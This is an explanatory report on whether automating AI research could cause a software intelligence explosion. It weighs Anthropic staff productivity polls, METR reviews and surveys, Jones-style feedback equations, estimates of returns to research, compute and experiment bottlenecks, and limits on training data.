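Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its progress was close to METR's, but its public wording obscured this. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between "just below 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's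 safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. In November, McCandlish promised a separate Anthropic report on the speed of its progress.

### Why staff report much larger gains

In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

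A claim like this is easier to judge if it has a precise meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its current AI assistance and losing all of it but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author considered such a gain very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would mean doing a year of this work in a month.

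Staff may have had something narrower in mind, such as how long today's tasks would take by hand. That question leads to high answers, since people do many of those tasks only because AI made them easy. For example, a researcher who would have drawn one chart without Claude might ask it for ten. The researcher gets ten charts' worth of labour, but the extra nine may add very little to the research.

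METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The doubling since Mythos 5 might be more informative than the twelvefold figure, because some of the same biases would affect both polls. But people who have just received a better model may judge it partly by how impressed they are.

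### What code counts can show

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. That share indicates how much of Anthropic's coding has shifted from people to Claude, but it gives almost no information about the pace of AI progress. The share could be just as high if the total amount of code had not grown, and the next model might then arrive no sooner.

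The amount of code per person is a more useful measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in the company's early years. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even so, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa finds this result in all the standard economic models considered. Others at METR disagree.

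In a simple version of this kind of model, coding makes up a share α of a researcher's work, and the researcher keeps spending the same share of time on it. If the same coding time yields eight times as much code, total output rises by a factor of 8^α, which is 2.8 when α is one half and 2 when α is one third. Output rises less than eightfold because each additional piece of code adds less when the other parts of the work stay the same.

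The assumption about quality is the weak point. If only half of the code now written is useful, then useful code has risen fourfold, and the same formula gives 2 and 1.6. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, and engineers who can produce a test or an internal tool in minutes will make many they would once have skipped. Kwa's estimate also concerns researchers' output, which can double without doubling the models' progress if experiments are the limiting factor.

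### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Workers elsewhere report smaller gains than Anthropic's staff do. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. METR expected this gap because people often use AI for things that are quick to make but not worth much.

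Respondents also put AI's effect at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. The 2025 estimate relied on memory, and METR had reasons to suspect that the answers were too high. METR's own staff gave estimates at the low end, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in an earlier experiment.

METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

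The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result provides little evidence about current models. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. But it does not show that they always exaggerate by the same amount, so nobody can correct Anthropic's twelvefold figure by subtracting a fixed error.

By February 2026, METR had newer data suggesting that AI was speeding developers up. But the same kind of trial had become harder to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they most wanted its help. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI would have saved the most time, and probably understated the benefit.

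## Whether gains compound or fade: the feedback equation

The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could keep rising, hold steady or fall back. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's research ability grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Most analyses of a software-driven intelligence explosion compare these two effects with an equation from growth economics.

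### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, a single number for how much AI capability or labour a given amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is effective research labour, which can come from people, AI or both.

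The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster research goes when labour grows. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve its software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

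Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The pace of progress depends on research effort divided by difficulty. With a fixed staff, effort stays the same while difficulty grows, so progress slows. Companies have so far kept up the pace by adding researchers and compute. Chip-makers, farmers and drug developers have also needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same pace.

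Full automation changes the equation because research labour now depends on software quality. Suppose every improvement makes AI cheaper to run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Suppose instead that every improvement makes training more efficient. The same chips can then train a more capable system, so the company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling of A is worth a doubling of the workforce here too, though they admit this is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

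growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Each time A doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^λ and difficulty by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, every doubling comes sooner than the one before.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. In a fully automated loop, software improves at a rising percentage rate if r is above 1 and at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

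### How quickly an automated loop would speed up

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Software quality has to double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

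If λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, even though AI still does all the research. The table compares the two cases with a third in which the forces balance exactly, using the same 4.5-month start for all three.

| λ and β | r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | about 2 weeks | 17 months |
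| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.70 | 5.5 months | 2 years | 9 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every row. That would be a large gain even over nine years, but by the end of those doublings, progress in the last row would have slowed to less than a sixth of its starting pace.

The 17-month estimate is less certain than r. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them, and the data provide little information about either exponent separately. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's model. If β shrinks in proportion to λ, r is still 1.39, but a tenfold speedup takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 32 months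 when λ is 0.7.

The model also breaks down if it runs for too long. In the 17-month example, an infinite number of further doublings would follow in less than two more months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in order and chips have limited speed. As software approaches its physical limits, r has to fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r fell below 1 after three doublings, the pace would have only slightly more than doubled.

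### How large the automated workforce could be

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one human workday. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

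This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all the output OpenAI's chips could generate, so the company would have to stop serving customers to run the full AI workforce. But even a small part of that workforce would far outnumber the few thousand researchers at the leading companies.

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it omits any immediate speedup from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers. Including that speedup would give an absurd result. If λ were 1 and the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold, a year of progress at today's pace would take less than nine hours.

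Jones's equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. But as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits what extra labour can do. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

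Evidence on large groups of agents is limited. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps them finish many problems sooner but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he examined, the gains on hard problems shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. If AI research is similar, millions of copies would accomplish far less than millions of researchers. The best counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It took 88 hours, and many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. But proofs are easy to check, so a swarm can quickly discard failed ones, whereas an idea for training a better model may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

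### How researchers estimate r

Estimates of r come from the years in which people did the research, because nobody can observe a fully automated AI company. When software quality grows at a steady rate, rising research effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, so r is the number of times quality doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled over the same period. If quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

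Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so a fully automated loop could overcome diminishing returns. Judging by the historical data, progress would probably slow if the number of human researchers stayed fixed, so the argument for an explosion depends on AI adding to the research workforce.

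Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research output using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of distinct authors.

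The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade. These intervals are wide largely because each field has only one average growth rate for its output. Computer chess has much better data because ratings show how strong chess programs were each year.

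Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't use papers. At OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, because that was roughly its share of research spending. Language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. Together, these figures give an r of about 0.96:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85)

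The growth rates here are natural logarithms, so 1.1 stands for a threefold increase.

An r of 0.96 is so close to 1 that a small change in any input would reverse the conclusion. It is also far from 1.9, although both estimates concern language models and cover overlapping years. The choice of whether to count papers or OpenAI's staff and compute affects r about as much as anything in the data.

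### Which way the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem is that compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from larger training runs, or been possible only because of them. The transformer, the design behind most language models, helps a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. If compute stopped growing, improvements of this kind would be worth less. The historical estimates of r are therefore probably too high for a software-driven explosion, in which compute stays roughly fixed.

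*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until their quality also reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, however much the algorithms improve. Real progress is unlikely to depend on compute this strictly, but someone who looked only at years when compute was growing could easily miss the limit.

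History alone may not settle whether gains compound or fade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. The model rules out a software-only explosion by construction, yet it can still account for steady growth in time horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025. Much the same record is therefore compatible with an r well above 1 and with software alone never being able to cause an explosion.

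Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research depends on both labour and compute for experiments, and only labour grows, r has to be multiplied by labour's share, about one-third. That would reduce their estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Counting papers or authors could bias r in either direction. For example, language models often use residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. The idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses that work. Such an omission biases r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, which would make their OpenAI-based estimate too low. Paper counts also leave out people who train models without publishing. If the number of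 these people grew faster than the number of papers, the paper-based estimates are too high.

It is even harder to say how the difference between efficiency and capability affects r. The available estimates measure training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. As Ord notes, a model based on efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. If one brilliant researcher could find something that a million mediocre ones would miss, gains in capability are worth more than the model assumes, and the effective r is higher. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown much more slowly, and r would be lower.

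Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Counting them would raise r, but the growth in compute seems to be the bigger problem, because correcting for it could bring every central estimate below 1.

Researchers who accept most of these points can still take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, gives it about even odds. An earlier version of his calculation shows how sensitive such estimates are to small changes in assumptions. Doubling the labour would multiply algorithmic progress by 2.3 if research with a tenth of the compute would go 2.5 times slower, but by only 1.56 if it would go three times slower. Few people at an AI company could confidently say which guess is closer.

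### How strong the loop is today

The equation for full automation describes a company with no human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's loop, in which people still take part, is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They trace one trip round it. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces still better algorithms. They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The loop sustains acceleration if

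(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

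For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point, so that the next doubling of efficiency arrives just as quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable help. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. The loop therefore has a little over half the strength it needs.

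Several of these choices probably make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers people's own tasks rather than the research as a whole. The calculation also combines staff estimates for Mythos Preview with a different model's score. METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4- to 2-fold gains in the value of their work. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would mean the loop has to become 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

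Naam was similarly sceptical in September 2026, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would still apply at every step and that a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. Naam's range overlaps with the one implied by METR's survey. Much of the gap between Naam's view and that of Cunningham and colleagues could therefore come from how much they think AI helps researchers now.

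The return to research matters just as much. If it were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling, that would put the return at 2.1 and the threshold at 7%. In either case, a gain of 9% would exceed the threshold, so acceleration would already be sustaining itself.

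However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower return. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill rightly call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure, especially how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, than for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

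### Why the loop could get stronger

The sceptical calculations and the 17-month example describe different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality doubles research effort, because AI does all the research. On the figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling of software quality today raises research effort by about 50%. With the gains from METR's survey, it raises effort by 10% to 20%. As AI takes over more of the work, the increase in effort should approach a full doubling, even if r never changes. A loop that is several times too weak now could therefore become strong enough, but only if r is above 1 once people are no longer needed.

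People who expect acceleration can also object that an average over 16 points hides a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gains are probably growing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whether the loop is above the threshold depends on the gain from the latest few points. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff estimates of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October 2026. If that model were less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, the poll answers would put the loop above the threshold, though they are weak evidence.

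The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, makes a more ambitious case. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI now excels at, because in both an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would also do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

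Extra speed and longer hours raise the constant k, which gives progress a large one-time boost but does not affect whether r is above 1. If practice lets AI overtake the best human researchers, as it has in programming contests, each gain in capability could add much more to research effort, which would strengthen the feedback loop itself. The comparison with mathematics is convincing for tasks such as making code run faster, but less so for choosing a new model design, where a fair test may require a very large training run.

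Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion. This makes an explosion less likely without ruling it out. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and β is 1.01 even in the example where the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months. Anyone arguing against acceleration has to show that the difficulty grows faster than an automated workforce could offset.

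### Partial and temporary acceleration

Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce what they call "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute by 45%, which makes the whole run about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the run would be only twice as efficient. Any further gains would have to come from the other process.

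Some improvements also have a low limit. If code runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the ones within easy reach. A company that starts using agents to improve its code may see a burst of gains and mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup of a small model's training code could be partly such a burst.

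Acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at finding algorithms, but not to improve equally at medicine, law or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities. It would probably show up first in software, mathematics and other areas where computers can check the answers. A narrow system might still discover a method that helps with everything else, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

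All these calculations treat the stock of chips as fixed, which makes acceleration harder than it might be in practice. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second kind of feedback, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the different loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, as their figures imply, economic feedback would need to contribute only 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. They leave economic feedback out of their calibration partly because it works more slowly. A better algorithm can go into use almost immediately, but a company that wants more chips has to earn or raise the money, order them and find the electricity to run them.

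## Whether experiments run short of compute and data

While a company waits for more chips, its automated researchers have to share the ones it has. A million of them could come up with a million ideas in an afternoon, but they would have to train and test models to find out which ideas work. If the company can run only a thousand experiments at a time, most of the researchers will spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers this the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion, but argues that one could still happen.

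AI companies spend far more compute on experiments and other development work than on training their finished models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

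These figures come from a time when researchers were scarce and expensive, so they don't show how many experiments a company would need if thinking cost almost nothing. The company could then plan each experiment much more carefully, and might need fewer.

### How well thinking can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2, and if they keep the same mix, σ is 0.

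The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes:

E = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Extra labour can raise research effort without limit if σ is 1 or more, but if σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling as labour increases. The table shows the effect of extra labour when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

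| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1.00 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.70 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

The 0.70 is an estimate for American manufacturing. According to Forethought, estimates from across the economy imply ceilings of between 2 and 100.

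The ceilings also depend on γ, the relative weight of labour and compute, which Forethought sets at one half. If compute instead has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, and σ is 0.83, a hundredfold rise in labour only triples research effort, and the ceiling drops from 32 to below 8.

Even a hard ceiling allows a burst of progress, so a shortage of compute could cut an intelligence explosion short without preventing it. Suppose the ceiling is 32, labour is practically unlimited from the first day, and λ and β are both 1. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months at the starting pace, it would double five times in about six months instead of almost two years. By then, the remaining ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have fallen back to its original pace, and it would keep slowing.

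### What four companies did as compute got cheaper

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the conditions for runaway growth depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simpler model without compute. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, runaway growth is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

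They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 combinations of company and year, they gathered or estimated staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and training compute.

Their simpler model, in which research depends on raw compute, gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about sixfold when pay doubled relative to the price of compute. If companies can swap researchers and chips this easily, a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

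Their other model counts "frontier experiments", which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. If those runs grow tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much compute. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

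A made-up example shows why the result reverses. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest training run comes to use a thousand times as much compute. A full-size experiment then costs a hundred times as much. In the simpler model, companies that buy much more compute per employee are switching to the cheaper input. In the frontier model, they are paying for experiments that have become far more expensive relative to staff, which they would be unlikely to do if staff could replace the experiments.

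The frontier estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the model fits the data closely.

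Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, which is nearly 30 times the ratio in the earlier paper. The earlier paper's method relies on changes over time, so the same error in every year would not affect its results. But nobody outside the companies knows how much the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024.

The simpler model's estimate is also fragile: it falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The second figure is below the threshold of 1, so it implies a ceiling, although Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. AI companies also had other reasons to buy compute in those years, such as the discovery that larger models worked better, so they may not have been responding to its price.

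Neither estimate is good enough to settle the question. The choice of model matters more, and which model is right depends on whether research on larger AI systems needs larger experiments.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers often test an idea on several small models and extrapolate the results to a large one. Forethought argues that automated researchers could do much more of this. To escape the limit on compute, though, they would need to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to full-size training runs. If the experiments stayed at a thousandth of full size, they would have to grow as fast as the training runs.

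History suggests this is difficult, because the most valuable improvements have often shown little benefit in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much more compute the old methods needed to match the new ones. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so their benefits partly overlapped.

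An earlier study had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding estimates from other research. They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute:

- **The transformer** replaced an older design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. In their tests, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that the gap was 352-fold at the compute levels of 2023.
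- **A better rule for dividing compute** between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at those levels.

These two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The measured rate of software progress therefore depends on which model is used for comparison. If a company keeps the same transformer design and trains it with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over a standard transformer doesn't grow, because the design hasn't improved. The advantage over the LSTM would also stop growing when compute stopped growing.

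Improvements of this kind are also hard to recognise early. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that saves memory. Researchers mainly tested it on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

However, the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues partly supports extrapolating from small experiments. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the 352-fold figure is itself an extrapolation and is unreliable if such extrapolations are. If the figure is roughly right, researchers could have predicted the transformer's success from tiny models by checking how quickly its advantage grew with size.

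The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text shows how extrapolation can fail. An influential 2020 version gave too little weight to training text, and a 2022 study corrected it. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models and partly to how the 2020 team counted parameters and set up training. Better researchers might have caught the errors in counting and setup without more compute.

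Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past improvements favoured large training runs. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academics already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found, but the historical record probably understates the number.

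### Getting more from each experiment

If a more efficient algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can train twice as many such models on the same chips. But its largest training run also produces a more capable model, so the number of experiments it can run near the frontier doesn't change.

Forethought replies that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Yet software progress doesn't seem to have slowed, which is a good reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential, although rapid growth in the number of researchers over those years may have made up for part of the shortage. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of advanced chips, which is probably enough to reveal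 many improvements that depend on scale.

Better researchers could also choose better experiments. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its average. The survey is tiny and the answers are guesses, but estimates of σ from factories don't capture this effect because they measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones.

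*TasteVal* (2026) tests more directly whether extra thinking can make a fixed supply of experiments more productive. It measures how much an AI researcher gets out of its experimental compute, and it tested Claude Opus 5.0 with four amounts of thinking. In one version, the model had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The more the model thought, the more it got out of its compute.

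Such gains may not last as spending rises. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speedup, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact level they reached deserves little weight. But if newer models also level off this early, a hundredfold increase in AI labour would be worth much less than a hundredfold increase in human labour.

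Other improvements, such as writing more efficient code or giving a model better tools, need hardly any large experiments. Forethought argues that only one such route has to work, so a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked all of them.

Some of these routes have clearly helped, but the gains have been modest so far. Josephson's team made a small model's training about 3.5 times as efficient by combining three techniques that work at any scale, whereas the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. DeepSeek did better with limited hardware. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that the most important techniques DeepSeek used also work best at large scale.

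Most of this historical evidence concerns a model's initial training on text. It leaves out reasoning models and the later training that has produced much of the recent progress. That training often uses smaller models but many experiments, so it may depend on compute differently.

Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in less than a year. It considers a σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely, mainly because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausibly low. This is a judgement about what unlimited AI labour could achieve, which nobody has observed. Forethought also says that values within this range give similar results early in an explosion. With equal weights on labour and compute, though, a thousandfold rise in labour would make research effort about 32 times as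 large if σ is 1 and only 10 times as large if σ is 0.83. If OpenAI could run millions of automated researchers, this difference would matter from the start.

### When the data runs out

Language models learn mainly from text written by people. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Villalobos and others, report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can also learn from demonstrations by human experts, but once a model is better than every expert at a task, the experts have little left to teach it.

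Companies already get around part of this problem with synthetic data, which AI models generate. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, a program can check the answers, and training can then reinforce the methods that worked. This lets the model improve without new human text, as long as the check is reliable and takes little compute.

Mathematics and coding can overcome the shortage of human data much more easily than biology can, because experiments in those fields are faster. A program that tests a code change in one minute could run more than 500,000 tests a year on one machine. A laboratory experiment on living cells that takes two weeks can be repeated only 26 times a year, and the results may be hard to interpret. Extra chips wouldn't make the cells grow faster, though building more laboratories would help.

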